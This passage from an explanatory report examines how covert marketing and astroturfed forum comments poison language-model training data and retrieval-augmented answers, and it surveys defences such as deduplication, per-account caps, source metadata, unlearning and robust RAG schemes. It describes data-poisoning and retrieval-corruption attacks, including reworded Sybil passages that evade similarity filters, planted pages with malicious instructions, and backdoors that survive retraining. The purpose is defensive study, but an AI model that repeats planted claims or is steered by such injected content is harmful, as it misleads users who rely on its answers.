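Outside researchers work from public posts. Platforms can also see the internet addresses and devices that accounts use, so they may find that two accounts whose public posts have nothing in common share a phone. Schoch and colleagues note that Twitter mentioned such private data when it disclosed campaigns, along with tips from industry partners and law enforcement.

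Reddit also knows which account cast each vote, while the public sees only a comment's total score, which Reddit alters slightly. Reddit could build a coordination network from votes alone and find a ring of accounts that never post. Deleted posts are also easier for the platform to study. Saeed and colleagues could count deletions only by comparing the live site with an archive, and Reddit's planned closure of its older public data interface will make such archives harder to maintain.

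Reddit says its upgraded detection tools found 25,000 spam posts and comments a day between January and March 2026, and that users' exposure to spam fell by 20% in a year, The Next Web reported. The company says it now uses language models to detect subtle signs of coordination and artificial hype that its older tools missed. MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026) reports the company's claim that it also removes roughly two million fake votes a day.

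These are Reddit's claims, and outsiders can't check them. A count of caught posts doesn't show how many got through, and it can rise because detection has improved or because there is more spam. The fall in exposure is more informative, but it also leaves out planted comments that are never recognised as spam.

People still do much of the detection. Reddit disclosed that volunteer moderators made more than half of all removals in the second half of 2025. That total covers every kind of rule-breaking, so it doesn't show who finds most of the covert marketing. Moderators know their forum's habits, but they can't see the addresses, devices or individual votes that Reddit's staff can.

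Reddit also checks new accounts for warning signs before letting them post, which gives marketers another reason to buy old ones. In May 2025, soon after the Zurich experiment became public, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the site would need to confirm that users are human. He planned to use outside services so Reddit would not learn users' names.

A check that account holders are human could make it much harder for software to open and run accounts in bulk. It wouldn't stop people who are paid to comment, or who pass the check and then paste in chatbot text. It would also do little against one person with twenty accounts, unless the verification service could tell Reddit that the same person had verified all of them.

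## Using coordination signals to filter training data

A platform that suspects a ring of accounts can compare what the accounts did over weeks or months, but a developer preparing a training corpus usually scores one page at a time. By that stage, text extraction has often removed the details needed for the comparison. Graf and colleagues also point out that current filters don't distinguish a page's main text from the comments under it. If a seller plants forty comments about one dehumidifier on forty pages, the filter scores each page without connecting it to the others.

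*The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of how well models judge sources, points out that pretraining text comes without metadata, so models can learn to tell sources apart mainly by superficial style. A paid poster can easily copy that style.

### Which signals survive

| Signal | Text from a web crawl | Licensed Reddit feed | Reddit's own records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wording of the comment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
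| Thread it appeared in | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Username | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Time and score | Sometimes | Probably | Yes |
| Later deletion | Only if someone crawls the page again | Yes | Yes |
| Who cast each vote | No | Apparently not | Yes |
| Devices and internet addresses | No | No | Yes |

When usernames and dates are missing from crawled text, they were often lost after the crawl. Common Crawl stores each page's original HTML, which often includes a username and date beside each comment, but the text extractor may drop them or leave them in as unlabeled text. A developer could recover them from the stored pages, but would need separate rules for each kind of forum software. Even then, the same username on two sites may belong to two people.

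A licensed feed keeps more information about accounts. Reddit's *Privacy Policy* counts usernames, some profile information and "related metadata" as public content. According to *reddit releases new content policy locking public data* (2024), public content also includes karma scores (users' running totals from votes), but Reddit doesn't license email or IP addresses. A buyer could therefore build a coordination network by linking accounts that post in the same threads. Outsiders don't know whether any buyer does this, or whether the unlisted "enhanced signals" in Google's licence already include something similar.

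Reddit could also do the analysis itself and supply only the result. It already rates accounts for its moderators. Reddit says its Reputation Filter uses signals such as karma and account verification, and that moderators reverse its removals less often than those made by simple limits on karma and account age. But this score is meant to catch spammers, and marketers buy aged accounts because they look respectable. X's Community Notes, which lets users add corrections to posts, also gives more influence to people with a good record. According to Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, new raters must make at least ten ratings before their ratings can count, but a patient organiser can meet that threshold.

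A score for coordination would have to use votes, devices and shared targets. Reddit could give linked accounts a common group number, but that might reveal that someone's anonymous account about an illness and their main account belong to the same person. It would be safer to give each comment a weight. If Reddit believed one organiser had written twenty comments making the same claim, it could send each with a weight of 1/20. A buyer of the data would learn much less about which accounts were connected, but would have to trust Reddit's judgement.

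### Why paraphrasing defeats duplicate removal

Developers already remove near-duplicates, but this made no difference to the planted comments in the test by Graf and colleagues. The other measures discussed here are proposals, because nobody appears to have tested how much planted forum text they would keep out of a corpus.

*Beam Model Technical Report* describes a typical current method. It removes exact copies, uses a technique called MinHash to find likely near-copies, and then counts the edits needed to turn one text into the other. The developers wanted speed and accepted some false positives. MinHash estimates how many short word sequences two texts share:

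J(A, B) = sequences in both texts / sequences in either text

MinHash runs every sequence in a text through a scrambling function and keeps the smallest result. The chance that two texts have the same smallest result is their Jaccard similarity, J, so the share of matches across many different functions estimates J without comparing the texts directly.

The sentence "This dehumidifier is so quiet I sleep with it on" contains eight three-word sequences. Changing "sleep" to "nap" leaves five of them intact, so J is 5/11, or about 0.45. If the poster writes "I run this dehumidifier all night and never hear it", the two sentences share no three-word sequences and J is 0.

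*DecomposeRL* (2026) used a MinHash threshold of 0.7 to remove duplicate claims from a fact-checking model's training data. That threshold would have kept both rewrites. The method missed paraphrased claims, so the developers added a second pass that compared meanings.

Comparing meanings across a whole corpus is harder. *SemHash-LLM* (2026) warns that the amount of computation and the choice of threshold are difficult to control across billions of documents. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a system that does this at web scale, but notes that any fixed threshold can mistake different documents in a specialised field for duplicates because they share so much vocabulary. The system therefore adds up penalties instead of discarding a document after one close match.

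These systems compare whole documents, though, so they may miss a planted claim repeated on two pages that have nothing else in common. A filter for comments would have to compare passages. *Institutional Books* (2026) shows that developers can look for near-duplicate passages in a collection of 1.39 billion paragraphs from books. The project mostly marked the duplicates instead of removing them, so that later users could decide what to do with them.

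### Grouping comments by claim

A developer would do better to group comments by the claim they make than by similar meaning, since "this machine is quiet" and "this machine is noisy" are about the same thing and may be scored as similar. A language model can first reduce each comment to a short claim, such as "model X is quiet at night".

The developer could then look for bursts of posts making the same claim. Suppose a certain claim appears twice a week on average, posted by owners acting independently. The chance of eight or more such posts in a given week is about 0.11%, so a developer tracking 100,000 claims with the same average would expect about 110 bursts every week by chance. Real events cause many more, because a sale or a popular review can bring in dozens of new owners at once. An organiser can also avoid a burst by posting slowly.

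The closest test of this idea is the experiment with fake Telegram channels, in which comparing the meanings of messages worked much better against busy campaigns than quiet ones. But the experiment measured only how well the method identified fake channels, and nobody trained a model on the filtered text.

Graf and colleagues propose a simpler timing check that compares copies of a page from successive crawls and flags new comments as riskier. They also suggest giving less weight to pages that accept posts without an account, and extracting comments separately so that a developer can drop them or filter them more strictly. None of these methods would distinguish a planted comment from an honest one on the same page.

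### Capping what one account can contribute

A cap limits the damage without requiring anyone to decide which comments are fake. Suppose a seller has 20 accounts post 20 comments each, all worded differently and all claiming that one dehumidifier is the quietest. The comments are on ordinary pages that pass the document-level filter, so all 400 enter the corpus. If the developer keeps at most c passages per account for each claim, the number left is

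K = Σ min(nₐ, c)

where nₐ is the number of passages in which account a makes the claim. With c set to 1, only 20 of the 400 comments remain.

The cap fails if the seller uses 400 accounts and posts once from each. To stop that, the developer needs to know which accounts belong together and apply the cap to the whole group. The last column of this table assumes that 100 other accounts each recommend a rival once, and gives the planted claim's share of all the passages:

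| Accounts | Cap | Planted passages left | Share of passages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | None | 400 | 80% |
| 20 | One per account and claim | 20 | 17% |
| 400 | One per account and claim | 400 | 80% |
| 400 | One per group and claim, all accounts linked | 1 | 1% |
| 400 | One per group and claim, 300 accounts linked | 101 | 50% |

In the simplified picture of training used earlier, that share is also the probability the model gives the planted claim. Missing a quarter of the accounts therefore leaves the seller with half the passages. Because of the account cap, though, the seller still has to obtain 380 more accounts with believable histories, which cost much more than extra comments.

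A cap on comments per account does little harm to honest agreement, because if forty owners each post once, all forty comments stay in the data. A cap on comments per thread would be cruder, since it could reduce forty honest answers about whether a machine is quiet to one.

The result also depends on how broadly the developer defines a claim. If "quiet", "fine in a bedroom" and "never wakes the baby" count as three claims, each account can get three passages into the training data. A broader definition would prevent this but merge separate observations. If the pipeline repeats good pages, as Olmo 3's does, the developer would also have to apply the cap after that step.

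### Waiting for moderators and honouring deletions

A developer could hold back new comments for, say, three months and then use only those still on the site, which would exclude any that moderators had deleted. The developer would have to check each page again after the delay, because an old crawl may include comments that were deleted later. The model would lose some recent knowledge, which live search can partly supply, and the delay doesn't filter out fake comments that nobody notices.

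Buyers of Reddit's data have less excuse for keeping deleted comments. Reddit's policy bars them from using deleted posts or comments, according to Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Unveils Public Content Policy as License Deals Expand* (2024). In its lawsuit against Anthropic over alleged scraping, Reddit said that licensees must use an interface that notifies them of deletions, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Sues Anthropic For Allegedly Scraping Data To Train Chatbot*. A company that scrapes the site does not get these notices. The case has been slow to reach these questions. In March 2026 a federal judge sent it back to a California state court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Gets Anthropic AI Scraping Suit Sent Back to State Court* (2026).

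Reddit's stated commitment covers comments that users delete or that Reddit removes for breaking its Content Policy. It doesn't mention comments that volunteer moderators remove under their own forum's rules, and those comments could include much covert marketing. The blog Pixel Envy quoted the commitment in *Reddit’s Partner Policies, Applicable to ‘A.I.’ Licensees, Prohibits Using Deleted Posts* and raised a more basic objection, that developers won't retrain existing models every time somebody deletes a post.

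### Keeping the text but marking its source

A developer can label each document with its source and let the model learn how useful each source is, instead of removing doubtful text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this with invented biographies. One-eighth of the training tokens came from "useful" biographies, each of which appeared 100 times. The rest came from "junk" biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them.

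The junk in the training data reduced the useful knowledge that a model could store per parameter by a factor of up to 20. When every useful biography started with a special token, the factor was only 2, even though the model had no explanation of what the token meant. Junk that repeated the biographies of just 1,000 people did no harm, even without the token.

That last result suggests that a repetitive campaign wouldn't stop a model from learning unrelated facts. But "useful" here meant frequently repeated, and none of the biographies was false. A campaign that repeats one claim under one source label might look useful by that definition.

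In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained models on real web pages. For the first 90% of training, they put the site's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document. They left the addresses out for the last 10% so that the models would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to match that score. The researchers ran each experiment only once.

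The labels also changed the model's answers. On one set of common-sense questions, it scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% when it began with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. An address can't distinguish a planted Reddit comment from an honest one, because both come from the same site. However, scrambled addresses helped too, which suggests that the labels work mainly by grouping documents from one source. A scrambled label for an account, or for a cluster of linked accounts, might also work, but Gao and colleagues didn't try that.

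Labeling each comment with its estimated quality looks less promising. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match a model trained the ordinary way on 100 billion, while quality or topic labels made no noticeable difference. *MAPLE* (2026) found that keeping source information in news text gave a modest but consistent benefit, and recommended that developers stop removing it.

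These experiments measured general performance. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether models learn to trust reliable sources more. They gave famous people random aliases, then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements about who each alias referred to and on questions and answers about the aliases. Statements that began with one random string always agreed with the answers, and statements that began with another never did.

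In a second stage, the researchers introduced new aliases using both strings, this time without any questions. The model later answered questions about the new aliases better when the statement introducing them had carried the reliable string. The difference was small but statistically significant across 20 runs, and the paper shows how large it was only in charts. The difference first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and grew with model size.

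Several results cast doubt on this effect as a defence. When a string accompanied correct statements 95% of the time, the model relied more on the string than on whether a statement agreed with the other data. A usually reliable forum could therefore make its few planted comments more credible to the model. In one test, the model learned statements with a new string better than those with the reliable string, so a new account wouldn't necessarily be at a disadvantage. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that consistent-looking support from conspiracy theories could teach a model to trust the wrong sources. They used only toy datasets, and nobody has shown that the effect protects a full-sized model from astroturfing.

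### Who loses text to a stricter filter

A filter can wrongly remove some honest comments with little loss to the corpus as a whole. If 1% of comments are planted, a filter that catches 90% of them and wrongly removes 2% of honest ones would cut the planted share to 0.1% and keep 97% of all comments.

The 2% won't be spread evenly. The Telegram detector wrongly flagged some kinds of channel far more often than others, and the most coordinated accounts in the British election study included the pension campaigners. A filter like that could remove much of what a small group of dissenters wrote but little of what the majority wrote. Someone could exploit this by posting imitations of a real group's comments until the filter discards the originals too.

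Existing filters remove some people's writing more than others'. *Data Caricatures* (2025) tested 16 automated filters on African American Language and cites earlier work showing that the word blocklist used for C4 removed it disproportionately. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) describes a study in which GPT-3's quality filter was more likely to approve text from larger, wealthier and urban schools. It also describes research that used website creators' self-descriptions, as *AboutMe* (2024) does, and found that removal rates varied by topic and region. Coordination filters use different signals, so they may not have the same biases, but these findings show why their error rates should be measured for different groups of writers as well as overall.

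Graf and colleagues note that an attacker can more easily saturate the web in a language with little text, which is a reason to filter more strictly. But each honest comment the filter removes is also a larger loss in such a language. Marking suspect text or giving it less weight, instead of removing it, would at least let the developer reverse a mistake.

A filter trained on known campaigns also works less well on new ones. TrollMagnifier was trained on Russian accounts active between 2015 and 2018, and a marketing agency using AI personas in 2026 has little reason to behave like those accounts. Contribution caps are less likely to go out of date because they don't need examples of past campaigns.

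### Removing or tracing a claim after training

If a planted claim gets past the filters, a developer can try to make the finished model forget it, a process known as unlearning. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tested this on claims from scientific papers in Dolma. They wrote two sets of differently worded questions about each group of claims, used one set for unlearning, and checked whether the model had also forgotten the answers to the other. The table gives the percentage answered correctly before and after, for three of their tests:

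| Model and claims | Questions used for unlearning | Reworded questions | General knowledge test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3 7B, computer science | 94 → 58 | 89 → 88 | 59 → 56 |
| Olmo 3 7B, retracted papers | 88 → 45 | 85 → 78 | 59 → 59 |
| Llama 3 8B, retracted papers | 85 → 33 | 76 → 13 | 65 → 51 |

In the first two tests, Olmo answered the questions used for unlearning correctly much less often, but it answered reworded versions correctly almost as often as before. The third test used a different method, whose effect carried over to the reworded questions but which also lowered Llama's general knowledge score by 14 points. A developer who checked only the original questions would have missed both problems.

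Unlearning also requires someone to decide what to remove. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) describes a method that compares a model's output with trusted evidence and edits out unsupported statements. To remove accurate text, the method needs a policy or information about the source. Planted praise may be accurate, and for many products no trusted evidence exists, so the method would often depend on source records that the corpus no longer has. Unlearning can also fail when developers find only part of a campaign. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) points out that even retraining from scratch can restore a backdoor if some of the poisoned data remains.

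A claim is easier to trace to its source when the model has just retrieved it. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) explains that methods for tracing a bad answer to a poisoned page in the retrieved text don't extend to code-completion models, which have no retrieved text and whose developers haven't kept records of the training updates. *Large Language Model Sourcing*, a survey by Pang et al. (2025), separates methods that infer an answer's source after training from those that insert identifying marks beforehand.

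*DataDignity* (2026) takes the first approach. It trained models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles, so that the true source of each answer was known, and tested whether a scoring system could pick out that source from articles that merely resembled it. The method requires a collection of candidate documents to search.

*DebugLM* (2026) takes the second approach by training a model to identify the dataset behind each answer. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained this way was right 96% of the time on average across five datasets. A separate small classifier was right 98% of the time, perhaps because datasets on such different subjects are easy to tell apart. Tracing a claim about a dehumidifier to Reddit would narrow the search, but an investigator would still need the usernames to find out whether 400 people had made the claim or 20.

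## Weighing forum sources when a model answers

A system that answers from live search reads a few dozen pages instead of billions, and it has the URL of each one. It can run checks that would be too slow for a training corpus, such as comparing every page with every other. However, it often has only a snippet of each thread, and it usually has even less information than a training pipeline about who wrote the comments.

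### Blocking forums and screening snippets

After measuring how often planted text got into reports, Zhang and colleagues tested several defences. The simplest stopped the agent Co-STORM from retrieving anything from eight sites with user-generated content. This necessarily keeps out text planted on those sites, so the researchers ran their 176 questions with and without the block to see what the reports lost.

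Co-STORM normally retrieved 12.5 pages per question, of which 2.1 came from those sites. With the sites blocked, it retrieved 10.2 and didn't run extra searches to replace the missing pages. A language model graded the reports from 1 to 5 on coverage, novelty, relevance and depth. The average grade fell from 4.30 to 4.26 with the block.

According to the paper's abstract, blocking degrades the reports, but a drop of 0.04 points is weak evidence of that. Zhang and colleagues argue, however, that the grade mainly reflects how well the underlying model writes, so it would barely fall if the reports lost owners' and patients' own accounts. They tested the block on only one agent. A fixed list of sites also leaves out every small forum nobody thought to add.

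Screening each snippet would keep the honest posts if the screen worked. A common method measures perplexity, which is how hard a text is for a language model to predict, because some earlier attacks used garbled text that scored high. The researchers compared 300 ordinary snippets with 300 that had planted text added. Three versions of the test had AUCs of 0.62 to 0.68, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The planted text was easier to predict than real posts, so the usual filter would keep the adverts and discard posts by people who write carelessly, while reversing it would penalise people who write well.

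A language model could judge each snippet instead. Checking only user-generated content would add 7–11% to the number of model calls, compared with 33–61% for checking every page. Zhang and colleagues measured these increases but not how often the model's judgments would be correct.

They also checked whether manipulation could be detected in the finished report. Manipulated reports scored 0.86–0.89 for similarity in meaning to the clean report on the same question, where 1 is identical. Clean reports on different questions in the same topic scored 0.72–0.80 against each other. Reports on the same question should be closer anyway, so two clean reports on one question would have been a better baseline. Still, overall similarity is an unpromising signal because adding a single recommendation leaves most of a report unchanged. An operator also wouldn't normally have a clean copy to compare.

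### Planted pages in different words

When a campaign covers several pages, a system can also look for pages that make the same claim. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, tested filters that look for such matches. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved documents, and a Sybil is one of many identities with a single controller.) They wrote groups of six passages, with each group supporting the same wrong answer to a general-knowledge question. The passages in a group were either nearly identical or worded differently.

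A filter based on shared words caught every group of copies and none of the reworded groups. A filter that compared meanings caught many more, but it also flagged honest passages:

| Similarity needed to flag | Copied groups caught | Reworded groups caught | Honest pairs on one topic flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| 0.95 | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

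The middle setting would raise too many false alarms when comparing several pages. Ten pages form 45 pairs, so if the errors were independent, ten honest pages on one topic would have a 56% chance of at least one false alarm.

Lee and Kim also gave the model Qwen2.5-72B ten passages at a time: six planted ones, two that supported the right answer, and two others. The model gave the planted answer to 4.0% of questions when the six were copies and 22.8% when they were reworded. But it also gave the right answer less often with copies (16.4%) than with reworded passages (19.2%), and more often declined to answer or gave some third answer. A campaign that posts only copies might therefore keep a model from repeating a true claim about a rival, even if it fails to promote its own product.

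### What twenty agreeing posts are worth

A system doesn't have to decide which posts are fake if it can discount posts that depend on one another. Suppose n owners rate a dehumidifier's loudness, and each rating has an error with variance σ². If r is the average correlation between two owners' errors, the variance of the average rating is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For independent ratings r is 0, and this is just σ²/n. The effective number of independent reports is the number of independent ratings that would give the same variance:

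n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Twenty posts with r = 0.8 are worth 20 / 16.2, or about 1.2 independent ones. The effective number can never exceed 1/r, however many posts there are:

| Correlation r | 20 posts are worth | 1,000 posts are worth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* credits this discount to a 2026 paper by Wu and shows that it is exact when errors follow a bell curve and every pair of errors is equally correlated. For yes-or-no claims, it is an approximation. In the earlier example, where each independent post doubled the odds that a machine was quiet, twenty posts with r = 0.8 would raise the odds from even to about 2.4 to 1. Treating the posts as independent would raise them to about a million to 1.

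The correlation r is between the posts' errors, not their opinions. Agreement alone doesn't show that r is high, because twenty strangers may all call a machine quiet simply because it is quiet.

Using one average for a whole thread can also undercount honest posters. Suppose one person runs ten of twenty accounts and the other ten belong to strangers. The average r over all 190 pairs is about 0.24, so the thread counts as 3.6 reports. If the formula is applied only to the linked group, that group counts as one report and the strangers' accounts still count as ten, for a total of 11. If the person running the linked accounts is a seller, even one report is too many, because a seller's praise adds no evidence.

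Finding r is harder. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* proved that text alone can't establish whether reports are independent. It also tested the problem with more than 20,000 calls to a language model reading invented documents. When the model produced one report from a document, the calculated range contained the true value 94% of the time. When it produced 32 reports from the same document and the calculation treated them as independent, the range contained the true value 26% of the time. With 16 separate documents, treating the reports as independent did no measurable harm.

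A method that grouped reports by similarity didn't solve this. Changing how the reports were presented altered its estimate of the number of groups by 1.4 on average, while a fourfold change in the true number of documents altered it by only 0.04. A search product would need outside evidence of dependence between the reports, such as a coordination network or weights from the platform.

### Inferring copying from shared mistakes

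Shared errors can be evidence that sources are not independent. In *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava studied how to find the truth when websites copy one another. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so independent sources often agree on the right answer but seldom on the same wrong one.

A shared mistake is much stronger evidence that one source copied another than a shared right answer is. Suppose that each source is wrong 20% of the time, that there are 100 equally likely wrong answers, and that a copier takes 80% of its answers from another source. Two independent sources make the same mistake on a given question with probability 0.2²/100, or 0.04%. If one copies the other, the probability is about 16%. One shared mistake therefore multiplies the odds of copying by 400, while one shared right answer multiplies them by only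 1.2 and a disagreement divides them by 5.

Even sources that are usually wrong should seldom make the same mistake independently. In an example from *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015), two sources are each wrong 80% of the time, yet a single shared error multiplies the odds that one copied the other by about 49.

Estimating which answers are true and estimating who copied depend on each other, so Dong and colleagues alternate between the two. They first guess each answer by vote, then use the guesses to estimate who copied, reduce the weight of copied answers, and vote again until the results settle. According to *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015), researchers can also use follower links and reposts on Twitter as evidence of dependence, which makes the method similar to building a coordination network.

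Dong and colleagues tried this on 877 online bookshops that often disagreed about who had written a book. They checked the results for 100 books against the covers:

| Method | Author lists correct |
| --- | --- |
| Plain voting | 71% |
| Weighting shops by estimated accuracy | 79% |
| Discounting copies | 83% |
| Both | 87% |

Weighting sources by their estimated accuracy can work worse than plain voting if the method ignores copying, as happened in a simulation with many copiers. When several sources repeat an error, the error is counted as correct, and those sources then look accurate.

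Another simulation tested fakes against 25 other sources. When the fakes copied one another on everything, even 1,000 of them could not change an answer. Six could change one if they chose half of their other answers at random, because they then looked independent. Four were enough if they copied 80% of their other answers from a source that was right about everything else. Such fakes resemble aged accounts that post sensibly for months before mentioning a brand. Changing five answers at once took more than 700 of them, so the method protects better against broad campaigns than against a single planted claim.

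Forums also provide less data for detecting copying than bookshops, which listed 28 books each on average. A commenter may make only one claim about one dehumidifier, and a claim like "quiet" has few alternatives. With only two possible wrong answers, a shared mistake would multiply the odds of copying by 8 instead of 400.

The method is more promising for odd details. If twelve accounts all give a tank capacity that the machine has never had, they probably got it from one place, such as a marketing brief or a shop's mistaken listing. If it was the listing, the twelve may still be real owners who have heard the machine for themselves. Dong and colleagues allow for this by discounting only the part of a source's contribution that it probably copied. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) adds that such partial copying is more likely when a source's accuracy differs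 between the items it shares with another source and its other items.

### Answering from each page separately

When a model reads all its retrieved pages together, one bad page can affect how it treats the others. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) prevent this by having the model answer separately from each small group of pages. In one version, a program then counts how many answers contain each keyword, and the model writes its final reply from the common keywords without seeing the pages again.

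This lets the researchers prove, for some questions, a minimum quality for the answer whatever an attacker writes on a limited number of pages. Their tests mostly allowed one bad page in ten. On questions about recent news, the system was right 71% of the time without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary retrieval. The researchers could guarantee a correct answer to 38% of the questions with the system and to none with ordinary retrieval.

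The guarantee is possible only when useful honest pages outnumber malicious ones. A campaign across many pages can break that condition, and in a data void one planted page may be enough. The counting also can't distinguish a true claim that few pages make from a false one. If only one thread mentioned Sol Azteca, the fictitious restaurant in the Cornell experiment, it would probably drop out, but so would an excellent real restaurant with a single mention.

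*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea further by using search rankings. Its system also answers from each page separately, then checks every pair of answers for contradictions. It keeps the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict each other, and breaks ties in favour of higher-ranked pages. On one set of questions, using GPT-4o-mini and with no attack, it was about as accurate (66.0%) as ordinary retrieval (66.6%). When the top-ranked of ten pages carried malicious instructions, it scored 59.6%, compared with 31.2% for ordinary retrieval.

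Shen and colleagues prove that if at most a fifth of the pages are bad and the contradiction checker makes few enough errors, the chance of keeping any bad page shrinks towards zero as the number of pages grows. The proof also assumes that honest pages give compatible answers, which is often untrue of product recommendations. Suppose two of ten threads carry planted praise for one dehumidifier, and the other eight each recommend a different machine. The share of bad threads is within the proof's limit, but if each answer names a single best machine, the planted pair is the largest set of threads that don't contradict each other.

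A question that asks for several suggestions, such as restaurants, creates the opposite problem. An extra restaurant doesn't contradict the others on the list, so the page that mentions it isn't filtered out.

Shen and colleagues also assume that high-ranking pages will be hard for attackers to corrupt, because search engines have spent decades fighting manipulation. That is reasonable for a new website, but a comment planted in an old, busy thread benefits from the thread's existing ranking.

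Even so, answering from each page separately has an advantage over reading all the pages together. Twenty planted comments in one thread can influence only the answer drawn from that thread, so the seller would have to plant comments in more threads. Zhang and colleagues didn't test either method against their attack.

### Weighting sources by their record

Fact-checking records can help when unreliable sources outnumber reliable ones. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, prepare a set of test questions, get an answer from each source, and estimate how often each source agrees with the weighted majority. They update the weights and repeat. When a user asks a question, the system chooses the answer u with the largest total

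Σ vᵢ × 1[source i answers u]

where the bracket counts as 1 if the source gives that answer and 0 if it doesn't. The weight vᵢ is Nwᵢ − 1, where N is the number of sources and wᵢ is the source's estimated reliability.

In one example with six sources, two gave November 2018 as the date a television series returned, one gave November 2017, and three gave no answer. Voting picked 2018. The two 2018 sources had estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, for a total weight of 1.48, while the 2017 source had a reliability of 0.89 and a weight of 4.34, so the system correctly picked 2017.

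The method was much more robust than voting in simulations in which up to seven of nine sources were right only 10% of the time. But it has no formal guarantee, and its first round gives every source equal weight. If most accounts consistently told the same lies, that round would treat the lies as true and rate those accounts as reliable. Hwang and colleagues also warn that a reliable source can suddenly become unreliable, for example after somebody hacks it. The same can happen when somebody buys an established account.

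In a test on real sources, the system estimated that 17.5% of one politician's claims were true, close to the fact-checkers' figure of 16.5%. It was less accurate for a breaking-news account on X, estimating 66.0% against a true figure of 73.8%, because fewer sources had covered such recent events. Hwang and colleagues say the method is hard to apply to specialised subjects for the same reason. It is even harder to build a record of accuracy for someone who mostly discusses damp flats, because no news reports confirm what she says about her own home.

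### Training a model to ignore repetition

All these methods change what surrounds the model, but developers can also change the model itself. Schuster and colleagues found that adding a second copy of a social media table could make it outweigh a government table, then trained Gemma-3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to respond less to copies.

They used a frozen copy of the model as a teacher. The teacher saw two conflicting tables, and the student saw the same tables with one of them repeated. Training pushed the student's answer probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing

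L = 0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

where D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first term keeps the model's existing source preferences, and the second makes it ignore the extra copy. The researchers trained on conflicts between newspapers and named individuals, then tested on government agencies, social media users and tables with no source. They also told the trained model to consider credibility.

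Before training, repeating an unsourced table that conflicted with a government one shifted the model's answers by 45.9 percentage points. After training, it shifted them by 9.55 points, a 79.2% reduction. Without repetition, the model's preference for the government table fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points, so 72.5% of the preference remained. In conflicts between government and social media sources, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%, and the preference for the government source rose slightly.

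These results cover one small model choosing between tables, and the repeated tables were identical. Nobody knows whether the training would help with reworded forum comments. It could also make a model discount repetition too much, because two independent owners should count for more than one. Schuster and colleagues note that removing duplicates would have worked just as well in their simple test. But they argue that duplicates are harder to identify in real search results, and that removing them without regard to their sources would be inappropriate.

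### Choosing between experience and authority

Giving forums little weight is sensible for many questions about health and money. A wrong dose or a fraudulent investment can do serious harm, and regulators, hospitals and public bodies often publish better information. The Cornell test with an invented supplement shows the risk when an agent relies on users' stories instead.

Many questions have no official answer. Owners may notice a cracked tank long before a safety agency does, residents know which restaurant has changed its chef, and patients can describe living with a side effect that an official leaflet covers in one word. A system that ignores all forums would avoid many planted claims about these subjects, but it would also lose most of the useful evidence.

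Some assistants already leave out most forum content. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 hardly ever cited Reddit and often didn't search at all. When Goyal and colleagues let the two models choose whether to search, GPT-4o-mini did so for 3.6% of the advice questions and GPT-5 for 20.0%. Planted Reddit comments therefore have little chance of reaching the models' answers through search, but those answers also rarely draw on posts by real patients and owners.

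Official status isn't a perfect guide to accuracy, either. Schuster and colleagues point out that lobbyists can capture institutions, and that members of marginalised groups are sometimes more credible than the institutional view. The right ranking also depends on the subject. They cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

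A model would do better to judge each claim by whether its author was in a position to know it. An owner knows whether her machine kept her awake, but not whether it is the quietest on the market. A patient can say that a drug made him dizzy, but not how common that side effect is or whether a higher dose is safe. The model could use claims about personal experience as reports of that experience, and require a study or an official source for broader claims.

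This rule limits what a planted comment can establish, but it doesn't detect lies. An advertiser can still make up reports of people sleeping badly with a rival's machine or well with its own, and one is as easy to invent as the other.

### Showing readers where a claim came from

How a system words its answer determines how much a reader can discount a weak source. Suppose the system finds a single favourable comment about a dehumidifier in a Reddit thread. "Highly recommended for bedrooms" hides the fact that only one person praised it, while "One commenter in a Reddit thread said it was quiet, and I found no independent test" gives the reader a reason to look further. The second answer still names the product, so a seller who planted the comment has achieved part of their aim, but it doesn't suggest that many people agree.

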